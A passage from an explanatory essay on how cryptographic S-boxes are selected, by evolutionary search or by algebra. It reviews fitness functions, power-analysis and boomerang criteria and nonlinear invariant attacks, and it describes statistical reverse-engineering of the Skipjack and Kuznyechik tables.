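Adding up the whole table has a useful side effect. While testing different costs, McLaughlin and Clark noticed a fixed ratio between two of them and conjectured that, for every invertible n-bit table,

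$$\sum_{a,b}\mathrm{LAT}[a,b]^4 = 2^{2n-4}\sum_{a,b}\mathrm{DDT}[a,b]^2.$$

This follows from a theorem they quote, which obtains the squared LAT from the DDT by multiplying with matrices that only rescale a sum of squares. For the 3-bit table from SHA-3, the fourth powers of the LAT entries sum to 704, which is 4 times the sum of the squared DDT entries, 176. So a search that uses R = 4 and X = 0 also flattens the DDT, whether or not anyone intended it. The DDT is also much quicker to update after a swap. In their 6-bit tests, the fastest of the other LAT-based cost functions took 554 times as long to finish a search.

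The fitness function is therefore a proxy for nonlinearity, which is a proxy for resistance to linear cryptanalysis. Using the fitness function in place of nonlinearity seems harmless, since the program can compute the nonlinearity of every finished table and reject those where it is too low.

### The scores

A search should at least beat random choice. In the 2025 comparison of known and random S-boxes, James Kim (not the Kwangjo Kim of s2DES) generated 100,000 random 8-bit permutations. Their nonlinearity averaged 92.8 and was 98 at best, while their differential uniformity averaged 11.3 and was 8 at best. The AES S-box has a nonlinearity of 112 and a differential uniformity of 4.

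Kuznetsov and colleagues collected the results of earlier searches. In one, Tesař combined a genetic algorithm with a tree search in 2010. In another, Picek, Cupic and Rotim used the same combination with a new fitness function in 2016. The last column below gives the average number of tables that a search scored before it succeeded.

| Source of the table | Year | Method | Nonlinearity | Tables scored |
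|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average random permutation | 2025 | random | 92.8 | |
| Best of 100,000 | 2025 | random | 98 | |
| Clark and colleagues | 2004 | simulated annealing | 102 (but see below) | |
| Tesař | 2010 | evolved | 104 | 3,239,000 |
| Picek, Cupic and Rotim | 2016 | evolved | 104 | 167,451 |
| Kuznetsov and colleagues | 2024 | evolved | 104 | 49,399 |
| AES | 2001 | algebra | 112 | |

Kuznetsov and colleagues list the 2004 result as a nonlinearity of 102, with a success rate of 0.5 percent. McLaughlin and Clark list it as 104, and Clark also co-wrote the 2004 paper. Either way, searches had reached 104 by 2010.

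Since then, searches have come to need far fewer tables, but the score has not improved. Kuznetsov and colleagues needed about 65 times fewer tables than Tesař, and they report success in every run. They needed only about three times fewer than the 2016 result, and an earlier hill-climbing program from the same group had already reached the score with about 50,000 tables. They suggest that searches may be approaching the limit of efficiency for this target.

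Differential uniformity shows a similar gap. The best 8-bit table that McLaughlin and Clark found by annealing had a differential uniformity of 6. The search methods work, but they fall behind quickly as the tables grow. At 5 bits, McLaughlin and Clark matched the best possible values for both nonlinearity and differential uniformity. At 6 bits they reached a nonlinearity of 22, where the best possible is 24, and at 7 bits they reached 48, compared with 56 for the best algebraic tables.

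*Constructing 8 × 8 S-Boxes with Optimal Boolean Function Nonlinearity* (2025) presents tables in which each of the eight output bits has a nonlinearity of 116, the highest known for a balanced function of eight bits. The tables were built by combining 4-bit tables with multiplication in a small finite field, not by evolution. Of the 12,288 combinations tried, 2,304 reached 116 on every output bit. The paper also reports nonlinearity over all 255 XORs of output bits, where its main example scores 108, less than AES.

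This is the gap between IBM's criterion S-2 and the stronger S-2′, and it appears in a paper published three decades after Matsui's attack. A linear attack can use any XOR of output bits, so 108 is the figure to compare with 104 and 112. Many papers instead report an average over the eight output bits, which makes their results look better than they are. The same paper mentions a population-based hill climb that stopped at 104.

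*SBN Explorer* (2026) describes a framework for evolving Boolean networks, round functions and other small components as well as S-boxes. Its fitness functions deliberately cover only resistance to differential, linear and algebraic attacks, so that they apply to any component regardless of how it works inside. This is a sensible way to build a general tool, but it means the framework won't select against a regularity that those three measures don't capture.

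### Why the searches stall

Jakobovic and colleagues examined the fitness landscape, meaning which tables are one change apart and how their scores compare. Their program took a starting table, tried every possible swap, made the best one, and repeated this until no swap improved the score. The final table is a local optimum, which means it scores at least as well as every table one swap away. They ran this search about a million times on tables of 3 to 7 bits.

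Almost every climb ended at a different local optimum, even though the starting tables were not far apart. At 6 bits, 100,000 starting tables led to 99,583 different optima, and at 7 bits, 10,000 led to 9,998. The researchers took the starting tables in dictionary order from a random first table, because tables drawn independently would have been too far apart to show any connections. Reversing a stretch of entries instead of swapping two gave similar results. From 4 bits upward, no climb reached the best possible nonlinearity.

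The optima lie close together, so a program can get from one to another in a few steps. But many optima have similar scores, and each can be reached from only a few starting tables, so the researchers concluded that the scores give a search little guidance on which way to go. They saw a useful pattern only at 6 bits, where better optima tended to be reachable from more starting tables.

The study did not include 8-bit tables. Its two fitness functions were the nonlinearity alone and the nonlinearity with a tie-break, and a function that sums over the whole spectrum might leave fewer dead ends. Its findings are still compatible with the 100 percent success rate at a nonlinearity of 104, because a great many tables presumably have that score and Kuznetsov and colleagues' program stops as soon as it finds one.

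If so, two runs will almost never return the same table. Each run picks one member of a huge set more or less at random, so any property unrelated to what the fitness function measures will be about as common in the results as in the whole set. The exceptions are properties that come from the format of the search or its starting point.

### What the format and the starting table leave behind

Restricting the search to tables of a special form can make it easier. Picek and colleagues did this in 2017 with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding one bit, and a single rule determines each cell's new value from its current value and those of its neighbours. If the row is closed into a ring, one step of the automaton defines an S-box, and the program evolves only the rule. For 5-bit tables there are 2^32 possible rules, compared with about 2^117 permutations. Jakobovic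 and colleagues report that this approach beat all other heuristic searches for tables of 5 to 7 bits.

This format's rotation symmetry restricts some of the table's entries before the search begins. If every cell in the ring holds 1, every cell has the same surroundings, so the output must be all ones or all zeros. In an invertible 8-bit table, 01010101 can map only to itself or to 10101010.

Prévost and Martin (2026), in *A 10-Bit S-Box Generated by Feistel Construction from Cellular Automata*, filtered all 2^32 five-input rules rather than evolving one. Requiring equal numbers of zeros and ones left 601,080,390 rules. Two further conditions and the strict avalanche criterion cut that to 7,080, and a standard set of randomness tests left 53. A table built from any of these 53 alone would still have sent 0 and 1023 each to either 0 or 1023. Prévost and Martin saw this from how automata work,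 and mixed three layers of ordinary arithmetic into the eight automaton layers to break the pattern. They then measured nine properties of the finished table, including nonlinearity and differential uniformity, but none of them is a direct measure of rotation symmetry.

The table a search starts from can also influence the final S-box. *On the Pentanomial Power Mapping Classification of 8-bit to 8-bit S-Boxes* (Dimitrov and Baicheva, 2024) divides construction methods into four classes, one of which is searches that start from an already strong table. According to Jakobovic and colleagues, heuristic searches for all but the smallest S-boxes do better only with a strong starting point or a restricted format.

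The strongest familiar starting point at 8 bits is field inversion, the map inside the AES S-box. Swapping two of its 256 entries can lower the nonlinearity by at most 2, and a table ten swaps away still agrees with inversion on at least 236 inputs. Someone who suspected this origin could easily check for it, but the nonlinearity would not reveal it. Working with smaller tables, McLaughlin and Clark started from known tables with the ideal differential uniformity of 2 and found tables one swap away that score 4, with very few 4s in their difference distribution tables. So a search may not need to go far to find a good score. Neither Dimitrov and Baicheva nor Jakobovic and colleagues measure how far 8-bit searches actually move from an algebraic start.

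A search that starts from a random table can still produce one with algebraic structure. McLaughlin and Clark ran 100 long annealing searches for 5-bit tables with low differential uniformity, and 45 of them reached the ideal value of 2. The tables with this score fell into two groups. One had properties consistent with a known family of power functions (maps that raise a field element to a fixed power) and their inverses, and the other appeared to be based on field inversion. The search used no information about finite fields, but it seems to have found the same tables as the algebraists, perhaps because no other tables of that size score as well. The evolved 8-bit tables score much lower than the algebraic ones, so there is less reason to expect them to have the same structure.

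### Searched or algebraic tables?

Kuznetsov and colleagues defend searching for S-boxes, even though algebra gives better scores, because algebraic structure may itself be a weakness. Nyberg warned in 1993 that field inversion can give an attacker equations of low degree. The relation xy = 1 between an element and its inverse becomes a set of quadratic equations when written out in bits. Tables from a random start should lack this kind of structure, so an attack designed around a particular formula would not apply to them. Kuznetsov and colleagues add that search lets designers balance several criteria at once and change the fitness function when someone discovers a new attack.

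The usual measure here is algebraic immunity, the lowest degree of any nontrivial equation that every input-output pair of an S-box satisfies. NSUCRYPTO, an international cryptography olympiad, gave the value for the AES S-box as 2 in a 2019 problem and noted that this could be a weakness against algebraic attacks.

A counting argument supports the search papers. An 8-bit table has 8 input bits and 8 output bits, and a quadratic equation in these 16 bits has 137 possible terms. The equation must hold for all 256 input-output pairs, which puts 256 conditions on 137 coefficients. A random table almost certainly satisfies no such equation. A cubic equation has 697 possible terms, more than the number of conditions, so every 8-bit table satisfies some cubic equations. The highest possible algebraic immunity is therefore 3, and a random table almost always has it.

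So a search from a random start will probably avoid quadratic equations even if its criteria don't cover them. For the same reason, an algebraic immunity of 3 is little evidence about whether a table has some other kind of structure. Kuznetsov and colleagues' fitness function does not include algebraic immunity either. They list it and differential uniformity as possible additions for future work, and they report neither value for the finished tables. They claim that the tables have no hidden algebraic structure, which is a reasonable inference from how they made the tables, but they did not test it.

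Kim, by contrast, concludes that mathematical constructions score better on the measured properties and let a designer guarantee some of them in advance. Jakobovic and colleagues, who work on heuristic search themselves, see no clear advantage in it for most purposes. They make an exception for properties on which algebraic S-boxes do poorly, but say it is often unclear whether those properties matter.

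The gap in scores affects how many rounds a cipher needs. In AES, any differential pattern over four rounds involves at least 25 active S-boxes. With a differential uniformity of 4, each one multiplies the probability by at most 4/256, so the whole pattern has a probability of at most 2^−150. With a differential uniformity of 8, that bound rises to 2^−125, which is above the 2^−128 probability of guessing a whole block. A designer could compensate by adding rounds, but this would make the cipher slower.

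According to the NSUCRYPTO problem, the best 8-bit table then known with an algebraic immunity of 3 and the highest possible algebraic degree had a nonlinearity of 108 and a differential uniformity of 6, and the organisers offered a special prize for a better one. A designer can therefore avoid quadratic equations and still get a higher nonlinearity than the evolved tables' 104.

Mediocre scores do not show that a table lacks algebraic structure, either. Dimitrov and Baicheva checked every sum of five different powers of x in the field with 256 elements and found 152,320 that give invertible tables. One of these tables matches the S-box of the NSA cipher Skipjack on four measures, including a nonlinearity of 100 and a differential uniformity of 12. An analyst who saw only these scores might think the table was random, although a short formula produces it.

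Much of the disagreement is about whether widely known structure is more dangerous than structure nobody has looked for. The algebra in AES has been public from the start, so cryptographers have had decades to look for ways to use it, and in 2026 an AI model did use it. Cryptographers have studied evolved tables far less.

### Searched tables in real ciphers

Several well-known ciphers use searched tables, but most of the searches were not evolutionary. Examples include DES and Serpent, a finalist in the competition that produced AES. According to McLaughlin and Clark, Serpent's designers started with 4-bit tables and changed them at random until they had eight that met a list of requirements. The designers of PRESENT, a cipher for small devices, could pick their 4-bit S-box from a complete list of the tables with the properties they wanted.

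Among national standards, Kalyna, the block cipher that Ukraine adopted in 2014, comes closest to using evolved S-boxes. Its four 8-bit S-boxes each have a nonlinearity of 104, a differential uniformity of 8 and an algebraic immunity of 3. Its designers found them by search and accepted lower scores than those of AES to avoid quadratic equations. Kuznetsov and colleagues credit Rodinko and colleagues (2017) with a faster way to generate tables with these exact values. Ukraine's adoption of Kalyna shows that a standards body has accepted the argument for searched tables, but it is not clear that the S-boxes were evolved, in the sense of coming from a population that improves over many generations.

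There is no well-known case of analysts breaking a deployed cipher through an evolved S-box, and neither Kuznetsov and colleagues nor McLaughlin and Clark mention one in their reviews of earlier work. This is only weak evidence that such tables are safe, since few deployed ciphers use anything like them and analysts have had little reason to attack tables that are not in use. The cellular-automaton tables show that a search can leave a regularity its fitness function does not measure, but nobody has demonstrated that this regularity made a cipher in use less secure. The clearest measured harm so far from selecting S-boxes by score is the weakness of s2DES against differential attacks, but Kwangjo Kim built its S-boxes without evolutionary search.

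## 2005 to 2022: criteria added after the tables were chosen

Analysts have kept finding new properties to measure, often in tables that designers had chosen years earlier. Tables with the same differential uniformity and nonlinearity can differ a lot in these properties. Evolutionary searches also began to optimize for some of the new properties, in one case before anyone had carefully checked the definition.

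### Power analysis and transparency order

A chip's power use depends slightly on the data it is handling. In differential power analysis, an attacker records the chip's power use over many encryptions, guesses the few key bits that enter one S-box, and predicts from that guess which encryptions should have used more power. The predictions from the right guess should match the recordings best. *DPA Attacks and S-Boxes* (Prouff, 2005) reports that such an attack on an unprotected software version of DES needs 50 to 200 encryptions, compared with about 2^43 for Matsui's linear attack. Programmers can add countermeasures, but these roughly double the program's size and running time, which is a problem on a smart card. Prouff therefore looked for S-boxes that would leak less without countermeasures.

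The model is simple. The chip writes the S-box output into a register that already holds some value β, and every bit that flips costs the same amount of power. If the attacker's guess differs from the real key bits by a, the attacker predicts the power use from S(x ⊕ a) when the chip has actually computed S(x). How well a wrong guess performs therefore depends on how much those two outputs have in common. Let C_ij(a) be the number of inputs x for which bit i of S(x) equals bit j of S(x ⊕ a), minus the number for which they differ. For an S-box with n input bits and m output bits, Prouff's transparency order comes down to

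$$\mathrm{TO} = m - \frac{1}{2^{2n}-2^n}\sum_{a\neq 0}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_{ii}(a)\Big|.$$

The score is roughly the average gap between the right guess and the wrong ones. It runs from 0 to m, and lower is better. The original formula also takes a maximum over β, which turned out to make no difference.

Low transparency order conflicts with the older criteria, so a designer has to trade one kind of resistance for the other. A table that resists differential cryptanalysis well spreads its output differences evenly, so each output bit flips for about half the inputs. Then C_ii(a) is close to zero and the transparency order is close to m. Every wrong guess gives poor predictions, so the right one stands out. Prouff proved that functions with the highest possible nonlinearity have the worst possible transparency order, and that only affine functions, which are useless as S-boxes, can reach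 zero.

In *On the Construction of Side-Channel Attack Resilient S-boxes*, Lerman, Veshchikov and colleagues report that Picek and co-authors used genetic methods in 2014 to evolve S-boxes of several sizes with low transparency order. That same year, a group that included Prouff released a paper arguing that the definition of transparency order was flawed.

### The flaws in the definition

In *Redefining the Transparency Order* (2015), Chakraborty, Sarkar and colleagues examine the assumptions behind the formula one at a time. One is that every output bit is 1 for exactly half the inputs. That holds for invertible tables, but Prouff and a later author had also applied the score to functions for which it fails. Suppose the output bits come in pairs that are always opposite. Every output then contains the same number of ones, so a chip that clears its register first always uses the same amount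 of power. In this model, the attacker learns nothing. If the individual bits also have the highest possible nonlinearity, the old formula still gives this function the worst possible score.

For real S-boxes, a different assumption matters more. Prouff had treated different output bits as unrelated, which amounts to setting C_ij(a) to zero whenever i and j differ. In the AES S-box these terms are substantial. Chakraborty and colleagues put them back and changed where the absolute value is taken:

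$$\mathrm{TO}' = \max_{\beta}\Big[\,m - \frac{1}{2^{2n}-2^n}\sum_{a\neq 0}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{m}(-1)^{\beta_i\oplus\beta_j}\,C_{ij}(a)\Big|\,\Big].$$

They remark that the problems had gone unnoticed for almost a decade, although several papers had studied the criterion in the meantime.

The revised score separates tables that the older scores rank as equal. For the 3-bit form of the SHA-3 rule (SHA-3 itself uses 5 bits), on a chip that clears its register to 000, the expression in the large brackets is 6/7, or about 0.86. XORing output bit 0 into output bit 1 raises it to 10/7, or about 1.43, but leaves the differential uniformity and the nonlinearity both at 2. With the worst choice of β, both tables score 1.43. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar spread among ten 4-bit tables from different affine classes, all with a nonlinearity of 4 and the same algebraic degree. The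 revised scores of these ten range from 2.333 to 2.533, and related tables score as low as 2.233. The AES S-box scores 6.92 out of a possible 8.

Chakraborty and colleagues simulated attacks on eight 4-bit S-boxes from the family that the cipher PRINCE uses. Tables with lower (better) scores generally took more power recordings to break, but the largest difference was a factor of about 2.5, and a few thousand recordings were enough to break even the best table. Designers usually want no attack to succeed with fewer than a million. The scores also did not rank the tables perfectly, since a table scoring 1.66 took more recordings to break than one scoring 1.57. Chakraborty and colleagues still recommend choosing a low score, but only together with the usual countermeasures.

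### Evolving against the attack itself

Lerman and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion. Even tables with the best possible values of transparency order and similar measures had only slightly better resistance, so they dropped the proxy and put a simulated attack inside the fitness function:

$$\text{fitness} = \mathrm{NL} + (2^n - \delta) + (1 - \mathrm{SR}),$$

where SR is the attack's success rate, between 0 and 1. Nonlinearity and differential uniformity only take whole-number values, so the search could not profitably give up a point of either one to reduce leakage. A genetic algorithm with 100 candidates then evolved tables of 4 and 5 bits.

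For one set of tables, they measured the leakage from a real device, an 8-bit microcontroller running AES. They made 80,000 power recordings, each an average of 64 measurements, and worked out how the chip's power use depended on the data. They then used that leakage to simulate attacks on the candidate tables. This is more realistic than estimating leakage by counting ones, but they did not load each finished table onto the chip and attack it there.

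All the 4-bit tables that Lerman and colleagues compared had a nonlinearity of 4 and a differential uniformity of 4, yet they leaked at different rates. Some of the new tables did better than the known ones. But tables evolved only against an attack on the first round were weak when the attacker worked backwards from the ciphertext, which means attacking the inverse table. The fitness function had not included the inverse. When the researchers added it, the search found tables that did well in both directions against the simpler attack. Against the attack built from the chip's own leakage, it was still difficult to beat existing tables in both directions.

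The same program could also search for the leakiest table. One evolved 4-bit S-box had the best possible values of both older scores, nonlinearity and differential uniformity, but leaked more than any other S-box tested. With 15 recordings, the simulated attack recovered four key bits 98.2 percent of the time, compared with 96.1 percent for the S-box of PRESENT. An 80-bit key has twenty such pieces, so the chance of recovering all of them is 70 percent, compared with 45 percent for PRESENT's S-box. A dishonest designer could therefore choose a leaky table on purpose, and nobody could detect this from the two older scores.

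Replacing the proxy with an attack also has a drawback, because the score then depends on the chip as well as the table. Lerman and colleagues warn that a table fitted to one device may lose its advantage on another with different electronics.

### The boomerang connectivity table

An ordinary differential attack needs one pattern of differences that holds through the whole cipher. When no such pattern is likely enough, an attacker can sometimes combine two shorter ones. Wagner's boomerang attack, introduced in 1999, does this by dividing the cipher into two parts and following four related texts through both. If the patterns in the two parts have probabilities p and q and are independent where they meet, the combination works with probability p²q².

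They often aren't. Researchers found pairs of patterns that could never occur together, and others that fitted together much better than p²q² predicts. Usually the only way to find out was to run experiments. Cid, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Boomerang Connectivity Table*, replaced those experiments with a table that anyone can compute from the S-box:

$$\mathrm{BCT}[a,b] = \#\{x : S^{-1}(S(x)\oplus b)\oplus S^{-1}(S(x\oplus a)\oplus b) = a\}.$$

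The entry for a and b counts how often two inputs that differ by a lead to two values that also differ by a when we look up the inputs' outputs, change both outputs by b, and go back through the inverse table. The largest entry with a and b both nonzero is the boomerang uniformity, and lower is better. No entry is smaller than the corresponding entry of the DDT, so the boomerang uniformity is at least as large as the differential uniformity.

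It can be much larger. The S-boxes of PRESENT and TWINE, another cipher for small devices, both have a differential uniformity of 4. TWINE's has a boomerang uniformity of 6, the lowest possible for an invertible 4-bit table, while PRESENT's has 16, the highest possible. In PRESENT's table, the input difference 0001 never leads to the output difference 0101, so the DDT entry is 0. The corresponding boomerang entry is 16 out of 16. An analyst who looked only at the DDT would rule out a connection that in fact always works. (PRESENT's designers chose their table from a complete list, and TWINE's is based on field inversion. Neither table was evolved.)

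The AES S-box scores well, with a boomerang uniformity of 6 and a differential uniformity of 4. For tables with the ideal differential uniformity of 2, the new score adds no information, because boomerang uniformity is then always 2 as well. Other tables can have the same differential uniformity but different boomerang uniformities, even when they are closely related. Boolean Wiki's *Boomerang uniformity* notes that the score stays the same under affine equivalence but can change under a looser equivalence that also allows XORing an affine function of the input into the output. Differential uniformity and nonlinearity stay the same under both.

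Cid and colleagues used the table to improve an existing boomerang attack on a 10-round version of the cipher Deoxys-BC. They also explained why certain patterns in the cipher SKINNY had worked better than expected, and corrected some probabilities that earlier researchers had estimated by experiment. For an 8-bit S-box, filling in the DDT takes about 2^16 steps, while the straightforward method for the boomerang table takes about 2^24. The difference hardly matters when checking one finished S-box, but a search has to repeat the calculation for every candidate.

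The table also describes only the single layer of S-boxes where the two patterns meet, but the patterns can affect each other over more rounds. *Boomerang Connectivity Table Revisited* therefore extends the method to any number of rounds. In *Catching the Fastest Boomerangs*, Delaune, Derbez and Vavrille (2020) note that this interaction can span as many as six rounds in SKINNY. Over that many rounds, the result depends on how the cipher connects its S-boxes as well as on the S-box itself.

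### Evolving for boomerang uniformity

Djurasevic, Jakobovic and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evolution of Boomerang Uniformity in Cryptographic S-boxes*, were the first to evolve tables for the new score. They tried three formats: a plain list of numbers, a permutation, and a cellular automaton. They made 30 runs per setting, each with a population of 500 and a limit of 500,000 scored candidates, and ran a random search for comparison. The first two columns of results give the best value from any format.

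| Table size | Best evolved | Best from random search | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 bits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 bits | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 7 bits | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| 8 bits | 14 | 16 | 6 |

At 4 and 5 bits the evolved tables are optimal, but evolution contributed little. With the cellular-automaton format, random search found an optimal 5-bit table in every run, while the evolutionary runs sometimes didn't, because the format had already excluded most of the bad tables. At 8 bits the same format did very badly, with a best value of 42. The permutation format did better, but evolution still added little, since the evolved tables averaged 15.9 and the random ones 16.

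The most interesting result is an evolved 6-bit table with a boomerang uniformity of 4, which Djurasevic and colleagues regard as excellent and which is the best possible for a table whose differential uniformity is 4. On closer inspection, they found that every output bit is a quadratic function of the input bits. The fitness function included only invertibility and boomerang uniformity, so it did not penalize quadratic tables. It may even have favored them, since they are known to do well on boomerang uniformity. But low degree is the kind of structure that Nyberg warned about, and cryptographers already know it to be undesirable. No cipher uses the table, so the structure has done no harm.

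When the researchers optimised boomerang and differential uniformity together, the larger sizes were still difficult, and differential uniformity seemed somewhat easier to improve than boomerang uniformity. This fits the 8-bit results for nonlinearity, where searches also fall well short of the AES S-box. A designer who wants low boomerang uniformity at 8 bits would do better to start from an algebraic construction.

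### Nonlinear invariants

Linear cryptanalysis uses XORs of bits. Cryptographers had long wondered whether more complicated functions of the bits could also be used to attack a whole cipher. The Japanese telecommunications company NTT (2016) described a 1995 attempt that worked only at the edges of a cipher, and presented its researchers' new attack as the first to succeed on a complete one.

The nonlinear invariant attack looks for a function g that maps a whole block to one bit, such that g(plaintext) ⊕ g(ciphertext) is the same for every plaintext under a given key. Such a g is a nonlinear invariant, and the key is weak. With a good cipher, h plaintexts should all give the same value with a probability of only about 2^−(h−1), so a few dozen plaintext-ciphertext pairs are enough to detect a weak key.

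*Nonlinear Invariant Attack* (Todo, Leander and Sasaki, 2016) applies this to three ciphers. Two, SCREAM and iSCREAM, were entries in a competition for authenticated encryption, which protects messages against reading and tampering. The third, Midori64, is a block cipher that uses very little energy. The paper counts 2^96 weak keys each for SCREAM and iSCREAM (later raised to 2^97 for iSCREAM) and 2^64 for Midori64. All three ciphers have 128-bit keys, so about one key in four billion is weak for SCREAM and one in 2^64 for Midori64.

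If someone sends the same message repeatedly under one weak key, with a fresh starting value each time, an eavesdropper can recover part of the message from the ciphertexts alone. For SCREAM, this takes 33 ciphertexts and about 2^15 steps, and yields up to 32 bits of the message's last block. For Midori64, the attack can expose half of every block. The researchers confirmed the attacks by experiment. They were also the first to break a security claim made by SCREAM's designers.

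The S-boxes had passed the usual tests. Midori64's 4-bit table has a differential uniformity of 4 and a nonlinearity of 4, both the best possible at that size. It is also its own inverse, and its designers found it by searching for tables with fast circuits, not by evolution. Write an input as x3x2x1x0. The table preserves the function

$$g(x) = x_3x_2 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_0.$$

For example, it sends 0100 to 1110, and g is 1 for both. The same holds for all sixteen inputs.

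A designer can't reject every S-box that has an invariant, because all S-boxes preserve some functions. If you apply an invertible table repeatedly, each input eventually comes back to itself, so the inputs fall into cycles. Any function that is constant on each cycle is an invariant. Midori64's table has four inputs that map to themselves and six pairs that swap places, which makes ten cycles and 2^10 = 1,024 invariants. The 3-bit form of the SHA-3 rule has five cycles and 32 invariants.

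### What the round constants did

For an attack on the whole cipher, the other steps in the round must also preserve g. Midori64's mixing step replaces each of four neighbouring cells with the XOR of the other three, and this happens to preserve the XOR of g over the cells. That leaves the key and the round constants, fixed public values that the cipher XORs into the block to make the rounds differ.

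Midori64's constants are sparse, which saves memory, but they flip only x0 in each cell. Flipping x0 always flips g, so an attacker can predict the effect and the invariant survives. Flipping x3 would change g only when x2 is 1, which depends on secret data. For the same reason, the weak keys are those with zeros wherever g multiplies two bits together. Like many ciphers for small devices, Midori64 has almost no key schedule and reuses the same key material, so a key that is weak in one round is weak in all of them.

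This invariant depended on the S-box, the mixing step, the key schedule and the constants together. It is hard to say exactly how much each contributed, but the constants were the easiest part to change. The invariant would have failed if they had also varied from round to round in x3 or x2, even with the same S-box and the same scores. A table with poor scores makes a cipher harder to secure, but an attacker can exploit how the parts work together, and good scores for one part cannot rule out a weakness like this one.

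In 2017 Beierle, Canteaut, Leander and Rotella showed how designers can often choose constants that rule out such attacks altogether. Suppose g survives two rounds that use the same key but different constants, c and c′. Since the rounds are otherwise identical, comparing them gives

$$g(v) \oplus g(v \oplus c \oplus c') = \text{the same value for every } v.$$

So changing the block by c ⊕ c′ has a completely predictable effect on g, just as flipping x0 did above. If the mixing step also preserves g, then repeatedly applying that step to c ⊕ c′ gives more changes with predictable effects, and so does XORing these changes together. If the designer picks constants for which these changes include every possible change of the block, then g can only be an XOR of some of the bits, possibly flipped. An S-box with a nonlinearity above zero does not preserve any function like that, so no nontrivial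 invariant is left.

The proof covers invariants that the S-box layer and the rest of the round each preserve, which are the kind used in the attacks on these ciphers. It requires only that the S-box have nonlinearity above zero. A designer can check the condition with linear algebra on the constants and the mixing step, without computing a DDT or an LAT. *On Invariant Attacks* (Leander, 2019), a talk by a researcher who had worked on both the attack and the repair, covers prevention as well as the attacks.

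For some mixing steps, no small set of constants reaches every change, so a designer may need more constants or a different mixing step. The original attack becomes inefficient once the constants interfere with the nonlinear part of the invariant g. *Generalized Nonlinear Invariant Attack and a New Design Criterion for Round Constants (2018)* generalises the attack to get around this and proposes a further criterion that constants should meet.

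## 2015 to 2019: reading the selection process from the finished table

Some designers publish an S-box as a table without explaining how they chose it. IBM did this with DES, and the American and Russian security agencies have done it since. An analyst who has only the table can look for evidence that someone selected it for its scores, that it has a structure such as a short formula, or that an attacker could exploit that structure. Strong evidence for one of these may provide little evidence for the others.

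### What a random table looks like

The usual starting point is to check whether the table could have come from a random draw. In a random 8-bit permutation, the DDT entries for nonzero differences follow a known distribution, which Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko (2016), in *Reverse-Engineering the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznyechik and STRIBOBr1*, give as

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{DDT}[a,b]=d\big] \approx \frac{e^{-1/2}}{2^{d/2}\,(d/2)!}$$

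for even d. There are 255² = 65,025 such entries, so a random table should have about 103 entries of 8, ten entries of 10 and one entry of 12. By this formula, the differential uniformity is 12 for about 54 percent of random tables and 10 for about 40 percent, with an average of 11.3. James Kim's sample of 100,000 random permutations had the same average.

The LAT entries follow a bell-shaped distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of about 8. The largest entry in a random table averages 34.8, which corresponds to a nonlinearity of about 93, close to the 92.8 that Kim measured.

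Both calculations treat the entries as independent, which isn't quite right because, for example, the squares of the entries in each LAT column always add up to the same total. The match with Kim's sample suggests that this assumption causes little error for ordinary tables. But nobody can check a probability like 2^−50 by sampling, so figures that small are only rough estimates.

### Skipjack

Skipjack is an NSA block cipher. Its specification, published in 1998, lists a single 8-bit S-box called F and gives no reason for choosing it. In 2015, Alex Biryukov and Léo Perrin compared F with random permutations.

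F has a differential uniformity of 12, the most common value for a random table. This surprised the researchers, because designers normally try hard to lower that number, and the NSA had known about differential attacks since the 1970s.

By contrast, Biryukov and Perrin calculated that a random permutation has linear properties as good as F's with a probability of at most 2^−54.4. F's largest LAT entry is 28 in absolute value, which gives a nonlinearity of 100, worse than the 112 of AES. But only about one random permutation in 2^25.6, or 50 million, has no entry above 28, and even those would normally have about 28 entries of that size, while F has three.

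They concluded that the designers neither drew F uniformly at random nor generated many random tables and kept the best one. The second method would have required about 2^55 tables, half the number of possible DES keys, and computing a LAT takes far longer than trying a key. So the method that produced F must itself have improved the linear properties.

Biryukov and Perrin found that simple hill climbing is enough to produce tables that closely match F in both the LAT and the DDT. Their program starts from a random permutation, picks one of the largest LAT entries, and swaps two outputs to shrink it. It keeps the swap if this lowers a score that covers the whole LAT and gives the largest entries by far the most weight. The program works on one candidate, with no population, and they stopped it when the score was close to F's own.

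Biryukov and Perrin's other attempts show that a fitness function can leave traces in the finished table. Programs that scored S-boxes only by the largest LAT entry, or by that entry and how often it occurred, produced too many entries just below the maximum. F has no such excess. If the NSA used a search, the search probably scored more of the LAT than its maximum. This is weaker evidence than the probability calculation, because Biryukov and Perrin took their stopping point from F itself and had no independent reason to choose it.

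The timing also hints at a connection between the change to F and linear attacks. A secret memo of 25 August 1992, which Schneier obtained through a freedom-of-information request, enclosed a report that revised only the F part of the cipher. Matsui presented the linear attack on DES the following year, but other researchers had already used linear equations against a cipher called FEAL. Biryukov and Perrin say they can only speculate about a connection.

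They also looked for structure. One quick test is parity. Any permutation can be built from swaps, and the number of swaps is either always odd or always even for a given permutation. The 256 values of F form five cycles, so F takes 256 − 5 = 251 swaps, an odd number. Designers sometimes build an 8-bit table as a miniature cipher like DES, XORing one half with a function of the other, but this always gives an even permutation, so F was not built that way. F is also not a disguised power function like the AES S-box, because its DDT lacks the regular counts that such functions produce.

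These tests rule out particular structures but leave many others possible. There is strong evidence that F was selected, and it has no known structure. The best attack on Skipjack that Biryukov and Perrin cite relies on the arrangement of the rounds.

### The S-box in the Russian standards

Streebog, a hash function (which reduces a message of any length to a short fingerprint), became a Russian standard in 2012. Kuznyechik, a block cipher with 128-bit blocks and a 256-bit key, followed in 2015. A committee supervised by the FSB, the Russian security service, designed both. They use the same 8-bit S-box, which the designers called π.

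The designers gave several accounts of where π came from. According to Biryukov and colleagues, Vasily Shishkin said in a 2013 talk on behalf of the FSB that π was meant to have no analytic structure, even if that meant somewhat worse scores, and to take few operations to compute. At a workshop in Moscow in 2014, members of the design team recalled that they had wanted a "randomized" S-box to defend against unknown attacks. They said they had combined building blocks at random until they found a table that was good enough.

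Shishkin and Marshalko (2018), in *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box*, gave the most detail. They said that the table dated from 2007 and came from a pseudorandom search with five criteria:

- The largest DDT entry should be small. In π it is 8.
- The largest LAT entry should be small. In π it is 28, the same as in Skipjack.
- Every XOR of output bits should have the highest possible algebraic degree, 7, both for π and for its inverse.
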